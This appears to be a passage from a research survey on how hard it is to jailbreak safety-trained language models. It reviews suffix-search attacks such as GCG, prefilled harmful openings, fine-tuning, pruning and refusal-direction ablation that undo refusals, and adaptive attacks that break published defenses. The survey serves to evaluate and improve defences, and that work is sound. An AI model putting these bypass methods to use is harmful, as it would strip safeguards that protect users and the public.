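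Yang and colleagues also tested the method on refusal training, fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on data that included 2,000 examples of safe behavior. With suffixes of only five tokens, GCG succeeded 56% of the time and the checkpoint method 68%, judged by whether responses contained refusal phrases. The average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.34 for GCG and 0.50 for the checkpoint method. Some of the gain may come from extra searching, because GCG ran for 500 steps and was not tested with as many steps as the checkpoint method. Llama-3 also refused harmful requests before this fine-tuning began, so the checkpoints covered only a late addition to its safety training. The large effects on prompt-injection defenses may not carry over to refusal.

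### The Purple Problem

Researchers can also use ordinary GCG to track how difficulty grows, by recording what the attack requires at each stage of training. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three models never to write the word "purple", a rule whose violations are unambiguous. After fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. Kim and colleagues then found suffixes that made the models break the rule, and used adversarial training to make the models resist those suffixes. At each stage, they recorded GCG settings that readily produced a suffix that worked on many questions.

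| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna 7B | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 200 tokens, 3,000 steps |

After fine-tuning, the search needed longer suffixes and at least five times as many steps. Adversarial training usually made the search harder still, but Vicuna needed fewer steps afterwards. Llama 2 also required handwritten starting text. After adversarial training, this text only got Llama 2 to write the forbidden word with odd capitalization, and the model fully broke the rule only when the search left out the usual chat template. With these adjustments, the suffixes worked on more than 90% of test questions for every model at every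 stage.

The table shows settings that worked without establishing the minimum needed, so the exact ratios mean little. In a more controlled test on the Llama model, fine-tuning on more examples slowed the fall in GCG's loss, but longer searches still succeeded.

A 300-token suffix that works after safety training doesn't show that any 20-token suffix still works, because there are vastly more strings of 300 tokens than of 20. The target also matters, since a banned word is much simpler than a harmful answer.

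### Training that makes the search easier

Attack difficulty can fall during later stages of training. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used GCG to attack four successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage. GCG succeeded on 100% of requests before any of these stages and on 31% after the model was trained on example answers. The rate then rose to 52% after training on preferences between answers and to 54% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, so the later stages evidently weakened some of the resistance built by the first.

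Safety training can have the same effect. GCG succeeded on 67% of requests against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, compared with 36% against the ordinary version. The success rate of an attack in which another model rewrites the request in plain language fell from 98% to 75%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training had used adversarial prompts in natural language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. But they allowed only ten steps per attack, so the GCG figures measure success early in a search and may not predict the result of a long one.

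The results of adversarial training on text classifiers also depend on the attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the computation needed to push GCG's success rate to 10% or below. Training against a weaker attack that used random tokens never achieved this at any model size. Reaching 10% doesn't show that few working inputs remain, because GCG ran for a fixed number of steps. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that such experiments support only limited conclusions, since more attack computation could change the success rate drastically.

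### Removing solutions or making them hard to reach

Safety training can make an attack fail by removing the suffixes that would work or by making them hard for a search to find. A failed search looks the same in both cases, but if another search later succeeds on the same request and model, a working suffix must have existed when the first search failed.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, GCG failed on 73 of the 200 requests and the homotopy method failed on only one. A working suffix therefore existed for at least 72 of the requests on which GCG failed (or at least 60, using the higher GCG success rate in the paper's appendix). On Llama-3, GCG failed on 82 requests and the homotopy method on 47, so a working suffix existed for at least 35 of GCG's failures. The homotopy method's 47 failures don't show whether any suffix would have worked on those requests.

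Safety training can make jailbreak suffixes hard for an optimizer to find without removing all of them. It may still have removed many, because one successful attack proves only that at least one suffix is left, and nobody has counted how many remain.

The set of working suffixes also seems to shift, as in the toy case, where suffix 4 worked on the original but failed on the weakest version. Wang and colleagues took suffixes that had jailbroken the original models on 50 requests and tried them on the weakened copies. Most kept working on Vicuna and Mistral, but they often failed on Llama 2 and Llama-3, even though the weakened copies were easier to attack. The sets therefore aren't nested, so counting the suffixes that training removed would miss part of the change.

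Further training can weaken Yang and colleagues' checkpoint attack. They fine-tuned a SecAlign model on suffixes the attack had found, then attacked it again on 20 other prompts, and the success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Fine-tuning on suffixes from ordinary GCG lowered it only to 85%. The drop to 50% might mean that the new training removed working suffixes, or that it moved them to where even the checkpoint attack can't find them.

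### Would ordinary attackers find the same solutions?

The path can't create new solutions, because the original model's weights never change and so its set of working suffixes is fixed before the search begins. One could still object that the path might lead to suffixes so isolated that no ordinary attacker would find them, in which case the model would be safe in practice.

For Llama 2, other evidence counts against this objection. When LeVi and colleagues started GCG from well-chosen earlier suffixes, it always succeeded without any weakened copies, though a lenient judge scored the results. The objection is stronger for SecAlign, because ordinary GCG mostly failed there even with the same number of steps. Still, someone who had never seen a checkpoint could use the suffix that transferred to a related model, and Yang and colleagues report that other groups have since broken these defenses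 with attacks that realistic adversaries could carry out. Like the ordinary prompt injections studied in earlier research, the suffixes from the path gradually shift the finished model's attention from the user's instruction to the injected one.

The path has limited practical value against a model whose weights the attacker holds, because anyone able to weaken such a model could use the weakened copy instead. In one test in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 67%. The path is mainly useful for testing a model and for finding attacks that transfer to other models.

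Results on newer models suggest that training through weakened copies of a target can lead to quite ordinary jailbreaks. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompts that jailbreak Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, starting with weakened copies of each. They chose requests on which thousands of earlier attempts had failed. Training through the copies had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of request and target, though some rates were below 1%. Training directly against the original succeeded in only one combination. The steps again had to be small. When training went straight from a half-weakened copy to the original, all three runs failed at that last step.

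The successful prompts that Burzyński and colleagues inspected often relied on role-playing, which people were already using to jailbreak models. Because these prompts are readable, they provide little evidence about how isolated meaningless suffixes are, but an ordinary attacker could find prompts like them.

Direct training also did much better when the prompt writer was trained on eight requests at once. On gpt-oss-120b, it succeeded on 56.4% of attempts at new requests, compared with 54.3% for training through weakened copies. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that the easier requests prepare the writer for the harder ones, much as weakened copies do. On Gemma, training through the copies still found many jailbreaks that direct training missed, with a success rate of 44.2% compared with 7.0%.

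## Depth of safety training in the response, the layers and the weights

A model may be difficult to attack because safety training has changed it deeply. Training can be deep in three senses, and it can be deep in one without being deep in the others. It is deep in the response if it still affects the model's output long after the first words. It is deep in the layers if refusal depends on computation in many parts of the network. It is deep in the weights if undoing it requires a lot of further training or the removal of many parameters.

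### How far into the response the training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which have had no safety training. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer, fed both models the answer one token at a time, and compared their predictions for the next token. If $p_k$ gives the chat model's probabilities at the $k$-th token and $q_k$ the base model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

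$$D_k=\sum_v p_k(v)\log\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree. For both chat models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so training had mostly changed how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Safety training that changes only the beginning of a response is enough for ordinary use. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so cutting the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the answer 500 times less likely, with the other probabilities unchanged. Base models can also continue a refusal once it has begun, even without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and the words "but I cannot".

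Someone who runs a model can expose this weakness by supplying the first words of its reply and letting it continue. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully on 42.1% of the requests.

To fix this, they fine-tuned the chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This raised the divergence at later tokens and made every attack they tried on the model's inputs or outputs less successful.

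| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, same test requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the attack that its examples were modeled on, but it only halved GCG's success rate on the same requests. The gain against GCG has at least two possible explanations besides greater depth. Half of the safety examples had no harmful opening, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at ordinary refusals. The model may also now begin agreeably and then refuse. GCG's loss doesn't measure that later refusal, and a search with a different target might still succeed.

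### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues trace the concentration to the training data. People who write example answers don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation based on gradients. When training raises a token's probability $p$, the gradient on that token's raw score is proportional to $1-p$. If a refusal's first word starts at $p=0.02$, it gets a gradient of 0.98, while a later word already at $p=0.99$ gets only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradients at late positions become very small if the base model is nearly certain how a reply continues.

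Real base models are not that certain. In tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, which Lyu and colleagues argue is high for ordinary language. At that probability, the average push is still half of its maximum, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the concentration. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

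Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. The number of opening tokens that safety training protects is therefore an incomplete measure of how deep the training goes.

### Newer measurements of the response

Several training methods extend the effect further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Its staged method raised the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 to 9.0, from 3.3 with standard preference training, and the models also became more robust to supplied openings. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence that stays high throughout a reasoning model's responses on safety data but low on general data.

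*ShallowDefend* (2026) does the opposite and keeps the safety decision early. Its model writes a short assessment of the conversation, then a decision that controls the rest of the response. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The defense is still fairly shallow by the per-token measure, but it no longer depends entirely on a few words of refusal.

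Divergence also doesn't show whether a change makes the model safer. Suppose the base model is equally likely to refuse or comply at some point. The divergence is about 0.64 whether training moves the probability of refusing to 99% or to 1%. The curriculum measure avoids this problem because it tracks unsafe tokens specifically.

Even where the divergence is low, a model's activations deep in a response can still contain information about harm that the model doesn't act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a response. The activations at those tokens distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones much more clearly than the activations at the last word of the response, and the distinction sharpens as the response gets longer.

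### What restores refusal after a supplied opening

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) looked for the point at which a model stops acting on that information. Starting Qwen2.5-1.5B's response with an agreeable opening cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last token of the prompt still classified the requests as harmful, but the opening couldn't have changed that result, because later tokens don't affect earlier activations.

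Kwon then altered the model's activations during the reply and counted how often refusal returned. For each alteration, Kwon also ran a control of the same kind that should have had no specific effect on refusal.

| Alteration during the reply | Refusals | Refusals with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an early activation with the average for harmful requests | 100% | 100% (average for harmless requests) |
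| Add the harm direction | 48% | 14% (random direction) |
| Add the difference between refusing and complying states | 74% | 0% (random direction) |
| Block early attention to the supplied words | 24% | 1% (block as much attention to other text) |

In the first row, replacing the activation restored refusal every time, but so did using an activation from harmless requests, so any large disruption would have had the same effect. The third row has the strongest specific result. Kwon averaged the model's early activations when it refused and when it complied, took the difference, and added it on 100 requests not used to compute it. The same procedure restored 69% of refusals on Phi-3-mini, compared with 2% for a random direction.

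The position of the intervention mattered as much as its content. Adding the harm direction to the first half of the reply restored refusal on 42% of requests, about as many as adding it throughout (41% in that experiment). Adding it to only the first token restored refusal on 9%, and adding it to the second half restored refusal on 6%, even at double strength. Kwon concludes that the supplied words take effect early in the reply.

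The "reply" in this experiment was only 22 tokens long, four supplied and 18 generated. A change to the second half left at most 11 tokens in which a refusal could appear, so the experiment can't rule out a recovery later in a longer reply. Qi and colleagues' retrained Llama 2 usually avoided a harmful answer even after 40 supplied tokens, so that early window is not a fixed limit of transformers.

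Kwon also asked whether the supplied words actively switch refusal off. If they did, blocking attention to them should have little effect on a base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. But in the Qwen base model, the same block cut the share of harmful replies from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The supplied words therefore work mainly through a general tendency to continue a text as it began, which Lyu and colleagues also blame for shallow training. Safety training adds a smaller effect. When the block made compliance less likely, about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusal words in the chat model as in the base model.

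### One site or several

Kwon found no single component that refusal depends on, and concludes that refusal is spread redundantly across the network. Removing any one of the model's 336 attention heads left refusal intact, as did removing all the attention in a middle layer. Removing the first layer's attention stopped refusals, but only because it turned the output into gibberish.

This is compatible with directional ablation, which switches off most refusals by deleting one direction. Refusal can be spread over many sites and still depend on a single direction. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal signal along the same direction, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. Removing any one head leaves 9, so the model still refuses, but deleting the direction removes all ten contributions and leaves 0.

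The redundancy also helps explain why published counts of safety components disagree. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites studies that variously trace safety to 50 attention heads, 5% of neurons and a single neuron. As with directions, changing a component can disable refusal even if the model does not normally use that component to refuse.

Their own experiments suggest that the training method affects where refusal sits. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B from their base models in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with reasoning about safety, and on preferences between answers. They then copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which layers changed the model's behavior. The largest effects came from late layers in every case. This is weak evidence that refusal happens late, because a late activation already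 contains the results of earlier layers. The length of the refusal direction, relative to the size of the activations, is more informative. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked between about layers 22 and 30 after training on plain answers or preferences, but rose gradually across the network after training with reasoning.

Spreading refusal across components didn't reliably make it more robust. In Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's experiments on Gemma, training on plain answers and training on preferences each produced a circuit in which every component had a similar effect. Jailbreak prompts from one test set succeeded on 44.2% of attempts against the model trained on plain answers and 3.4% against the one trained on preferences, though the preference training used a somewhat different dataset. The researchers used existing jailbreak prompts rather than searching for suffixes, so their results don't show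 whether a spread-out circuit makes a suffix harder to find.

### How little it takes to undo refusal in the weights

Fine-tuning gives the most direct measure of depth in the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

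Depth in the response and depth in the weights are connected. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed most. Penalizing changes to the predictions for the first five tokens during fine-tuning reduced the final rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. This protects a company that controls how customers fine-tune its model, but someone who holds the weights can leave the penalty out. The recovery training did not have a comparable effect, and the retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful answers.

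Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked instead how many parameters refusal needs. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they estimated how much the loss $L$ on refusals would change if the weight were zero:

$$\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

This is the same kind of linear approximation that GCG uses for token swaps. Zeroing less than 3% of Llama 2 7B's weights, chosen because they scored high on refusals but not on ordinary tasks, eliminated nearly all refusals. Average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Zeroing weights chosen only for their importance to refusal also destroyed refusal, but accuracy fell to about 35%.

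Three percent of the model is still about 200 million weights, so the selected set is sparse only relative to the model's size. Weights outside the set also matter. Fine-tuning on just 50 harmless examples raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to 91%, and the rate still reached 85% when Wei and colleagues froze the two-thirds of the weights most important for safety. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original mechanism.

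A model can withstand large random changes to its weights and still lose its refusals after six steps of fine-tuning. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) adds random changes of increasing size to a model's weights and measures its safety at each point. The region where refusal survives is the "safety basin", which *AsFT* (2025) defines by a threshold on the attack success rate. A wide basin doesn't protect against a chosen change, because a random step of length 1 in $n$ dimensions typically moves only $1/\sqrt{n}$ along any given direction, or about 0.000012 for 7 billion weights.

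### Safeguards that resist tampering

Some developers try to make refusal deeper in the weights by training against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five with published defenses, against nine ways of altering them. They searched for each attack's most damaging settings, excluding any that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 out of 1.

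TAR, one of the defenses, lowered the worst-case score on Llama-3 8B by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result under outside testing was several hundred.

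Resistance to fine-tuning also need not carry over to the other kinds of depth. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a second defense, SEAM, which makes a model's general abilities deteriorate if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. On AdvBench requests, they found these success rates:

| Llama-3.1-8B | No attack | Supplied opening | Directional ablation |
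|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against directional ablation. TAR offered some, but how much is unclear because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test on a second set of requests.

The ablation figures count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, whereas the supplied opening was one fixed phrase. On the SEAM model, a single version picked at random succeeded on only 4% of requests, but one chosen using separate validation requests succeeded on 84%. So the large gap between ablation and the supplied opening doesn't depend on having 96 attempts, though a more carefully chosen opening might narrow it.

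### The three depths beside suffix search

Llama 2 7B has the most complete data. On the same 330 requests and with the same judge, GCG succeeded on 36.5%, supplying the first five tokens of the response succeeded on 42.1%, and six steps of fine-tuning succeeded on 87.9%. By the last two measures, refusal in this model is shallow. GCG's lower figure comes from only one search method, and the homotopy method later found suffixes for nearly every request in a different test set.

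When an attacker writes the opening of the reply directly, Llama 2 continues harmfully only about half the time. A suffix that only forced such an opening should therefore succeed at about that rate at most. The homotopy method succeeded far more often, though on different requests and with a different judge. This fits the earlier finding that suffixes change more than the first words of a reply.

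When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 to make its safety training reach deeper into the response, the model also became more resistant to adversarial suffixes. Across models, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) finds that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of held-out input attacks. The models it tested had undergone either safety fine-tuning or unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge instead of teaching refusal, so the correlation isn't specific to refusal.

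In other comparisons, models whose safety training is about equally easy to undo by fine-tuning differ in how well they resist GCG. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples brought Llama 2 7B to 88.9% harmful answers and a Gemma 7B model to 81.6%, so Llama 2's safety training was no harder to undo. Yet Lin and colleagues' GCG runs succeeded on 41.0% of requests to Llama 2 and 62.3% to Gemma. The contrast is sharper between Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. In *TamperBench*, all the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had average scores between 0.82 and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Yet in Wang and colleagues' tests, 500 steps of GCG succeeded on nearly every request to Mistral and on fewer than half of those to Llama-3. The Mistral versions may differ between the two studies, but such similar tampering scores can't explain so large a gap in GCG's success.

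Wei and colleagues found that pruning safety weights from Llama 2 made it much more vulnerable to existing adversarial suffixes. With under 1% of the model's weights removed, the suffixes succeeded almost every time. But they came from searches on the original model, so the result doesn't show that a new search would be quicker on the pruned one. The tests with suffixes also left out the system prompt that was used with the plain requests.

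No published study appears to have measured all three depths and the difficulty of suffix search on the same models. No one seems to have run the homotopy method on the recovery-trained Llama 2 either, which would show whether suffixes still exist for the requests on which GCG now fails. Tamper-resistant models need a similar test, with a fresh suffix search at a fixed budget before and after the defense is applied. If SEAM or TAR made fine-tuning harder but did not make the suffix search harder, depth in the weights would not explain why suffixes are hard to find.

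## Why a failed attack is weak evidence of deep safety training

Attack difficulty is worth measuring because a real attacker who has to work harder for a jailbreak may give up, run out of money or attract attention. Some comparisons between models are also consistent. For example, GCG succeeded more often on Vicuna than on Llama 2 in every experiment described so far that attacked both.

The best case for using difficulty as a measure comes from commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four models in July 2026 with the same toolkit of known jailbreak techniques. They assembled 1,000 attacks from it at random, and experts assembled another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

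| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The two kinds of attack tended to succeed in the same areas. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the five areas in the two weaker models. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models. The ranking would be useful to a government or company choosing among these four models.

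Zero successes in 1,000 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, because one can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million different attacks, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, up to 300,000 of the rest could still be universal jailbreaks. The toolkit also left out searches that adapt to their target, including GCG. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard, cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding no universal jailbreak in these tests does not certify a model as secure.

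### How a defense can hide its weaknesses

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem years earlier. An attacker normally follows the gradient to find a small change to an image that makes the classifier err. Some defenses make the gradient useless for this search, even though changes that fool the classifier still exist. This is called obfuscated gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect, which attacks designed for it could get around.

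Suppose a toy classifier errs whenever a certain pixel's brightness is above 0.65, and its confidence in the right answer falls smoothly as the brightness approaches that point. An attacker who starts at 0.2 can follow the slope toward an error. If a defense rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before classification, the confidence changes only in steps. The slope is zero on every step, so the attacker can't use the gradient to choose a direction. But a brightness of 0.7 still fools the classifier, and the attacker could find it by trying all 11 levels.

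The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a shattered gradient, one that is missing or incorrect. It also describes stochastic gradients, which change from run to run because the defense randomly alters each image or the network itself. A third kind of defense it describes feeds a network's output back into it many times, which can make gradients vanish or explode. If each of 20 passes halves the gradient, less than a millionth of it reaches the input.

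One warning sign that a defense is hiding its gradients is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail (*Defense Through Diverse Directions*, 2020). A white-box attacker has all of a black-box attacker's information and more, so should do at least as well. Researchers came to rely on a checklist of five such signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the checklist misses some cases, so a defense that passes it may still be hiding its gradients.

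These checks are harder to apply to language models, where gradients rank token swaps badly even without a defense. Wang and colleagues found the ranking almost equally poor on Vicuna and Llama 2, which gives no evidence, at least across the whole vocabulary, that Llama 2's resistance to GCG comes from a hidden gradient. A black-box attack outperforming a gradient-based one is also less suspicious than it would be for an image classifier. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a black-box attack that rewrites requests did far better than ten steps of GCG, but this may only mean that a short GCG run is a weak attack.

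### Attacks on problems with known solutions

A more direct check is to run an attack on problems that are known to have a solution. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) did this shortly before GCG appeared. It first used two older text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make chat models produce toxic words. With 30 tokens added after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on a LLaMA chat model without safety training and 8% of the time on Vicuna. Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak to show that it wasn't.

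The researchers tested the attack on GPT-2, an early language model with no safety training. They chose snippets of text that GPT-2 nearly always continues the same way, such as "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". They placed huge numbers of short token strings before each snippet and recorded the rare cases where the next token changed. If the text before "Barack" contains an opening bracket, for instance, GPT-2 may produce a closing bracket instead. The attack had to find a string that produced the rare token. About one string in a million worked, and the brute-force search had already found at least one for every problem.

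| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Safety training can't explain these failures, because GPT-2 had none. An original GCG run uses 256,000 evaluations, and that many random guesses would solve about 23% of such problems. The experiment shows that ARCA and GBDA often miss solutions that exist, so their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness. It doesn't show how common working suffixes are in a chat model, where the share could be far higher or lower than one in a million.

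Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images, adjusting the pixels by gradient descent to get toxic output. They succeeded every time. One of these models, MiniGPT-4, feeds images into a Vicuna model with unchanged weights. These attacks are open to the same objection as embedding attacks, that safety training on text never covered such inputs. But the researchers also conjectured that a better text attack would work, and GCG soon did on Vicuna, as the homotopy method later did on Llama 2.

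### Published defenses under stronger attacks

Many defenses for language models have looked strong only because their first tests were weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack for each defense, adapted it and gave it plenty of computation. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The table gives the best automated result for some of the 12.

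| Defense | Method | Threat | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Further training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | Protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Further training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | Prompt injection | 95% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Prompt injection | 71% |

Circuit Breakers is the closest of these to refusal training, since it changes the model's weights so that the model resists jailbreaks. MetaSecAlign had reported that attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time. The related defense SecAlign also failed when Yang and colleagues used its training checkpoints to attack it.

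More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in an online competition. They collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. Every scenario on which the search failed therefore had a weakness that it missed. This doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search, because hundreds of people make many more attempts. Nasr and colleagues also regard gradient-based attacks on text as unreliable and generally recommend other kinds, which makes a failed GCG run especially weak evidence.

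They wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they warn against comparing success rates across defenses. A defense that eventually fails may still have made the attack harder. They reply that a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary GPUs isn't secure in the way that good cryptography is. That is right for an attacker with money and a valuable target, but needing a day on a cluster could still deter a casual attacker.

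Mia and colleagues ran nine jailbreak attacks against several defenses on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. How much a defense helped varied considerably with the model and the attack, so a failed attack on one protected model is weak evidence that the same defense would work on another.

### Gemma 3 at four sizes

It can be unclear why the same attack fails more often on one model than another. Cakar and colleagues ran Soft-GCG, their fast search over token mixtures, for 500 steps on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models Google released in 2025.

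| Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 270 million | 1.000 |
| 1 billion | 0.577 |
| 4 billion | 0.336 |
| 12 billion | 0.000 |

The smallest model's perfect score is not evidence about refusal, because its output became incoherent after the optimization. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a success. Scores still clearly decline across the other three sizes.

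The judge may have distorted those figures too. On Llama 2, it had counted many harmless replies as successful attacks, even when the request had no suffix. The Gemma results include no baseline without a suffix, so the scores for the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models could consist largely of harmless replies. The judge can also count helpful answers as failures if they include a warning. Larger models might add such warnings more often, though this is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

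Gemma 3's larger vocabulary, about 262,000 tokens compared with Llama 2's 32,000, makes the search harder. Soft-GCG keeps a score for every token at every position, so for a 20-token suffix it adjusts about 5.2 million numbers instead of 640,000. This could make the whole Gemma 3 family look more resistant than Llama 2. Vocabulary alone can't explain the decline in attack success with model size, because all four Gemma 3 models have the same vocabulary, but it may have left the search barely adequate at a fixed budget. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of vocabulary and safety training.

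The budget was also small. On Llama 2, the researchers found that 2,000 steps gave more consistent results than 500, and they used tests on that model to choose how to run the search on Gemma. If the larger models only needed more steps or different settings, the table would look the same. Giving each model the same amount of computation would not remove the trend. A step on the 12-billion-parameter model takes roughly 12 times as much computation as one on the 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger model would get fewer steps and probably look even more resistant. Plotting success against steps for each model size would show whether the search on the largest model was making slow progress or none.

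Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in more dimensions or spread it more widely, and that this could change abruptly with size. But they report no measurements of Gemma's activations. All their experiments with the refusal direction used Llama 2 7B, so they have no results to support the abstract's statement that larger models also resist activation-based attacks. Soft-GCG optimizes for a response that opens by agreeing, so its failure doesn't test how a model represents refusal. Three usable data points, one of them at zero, also can't distinguish an abrupt change from a steady decline.

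Earlier work only partly supports their suggestion. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal cones with more dimensions held up better in larger models, which is consistent with refusal occupying more dimensions there. But an attacker needs only one direction from a cone. Arditi and colleagues' single edit succeeded on most requests to Qwen 14B, which is larger than any of these Gemmas, so one direction still controlled most of its refusals. Those were older models, and Gemma 3 could differ. Removing the refusal direction from each size of Gemma 3 would resolve much of this uncertainty. If that works as well at 12 billion parameters as at 1 billion, the larger model's resistance to Soft-GCG must come from something else, such as the difficulty of the search.

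### What it takes to jailbreak a deployed system

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted help with biological misuse. The second required more than seven hours and a new attack.

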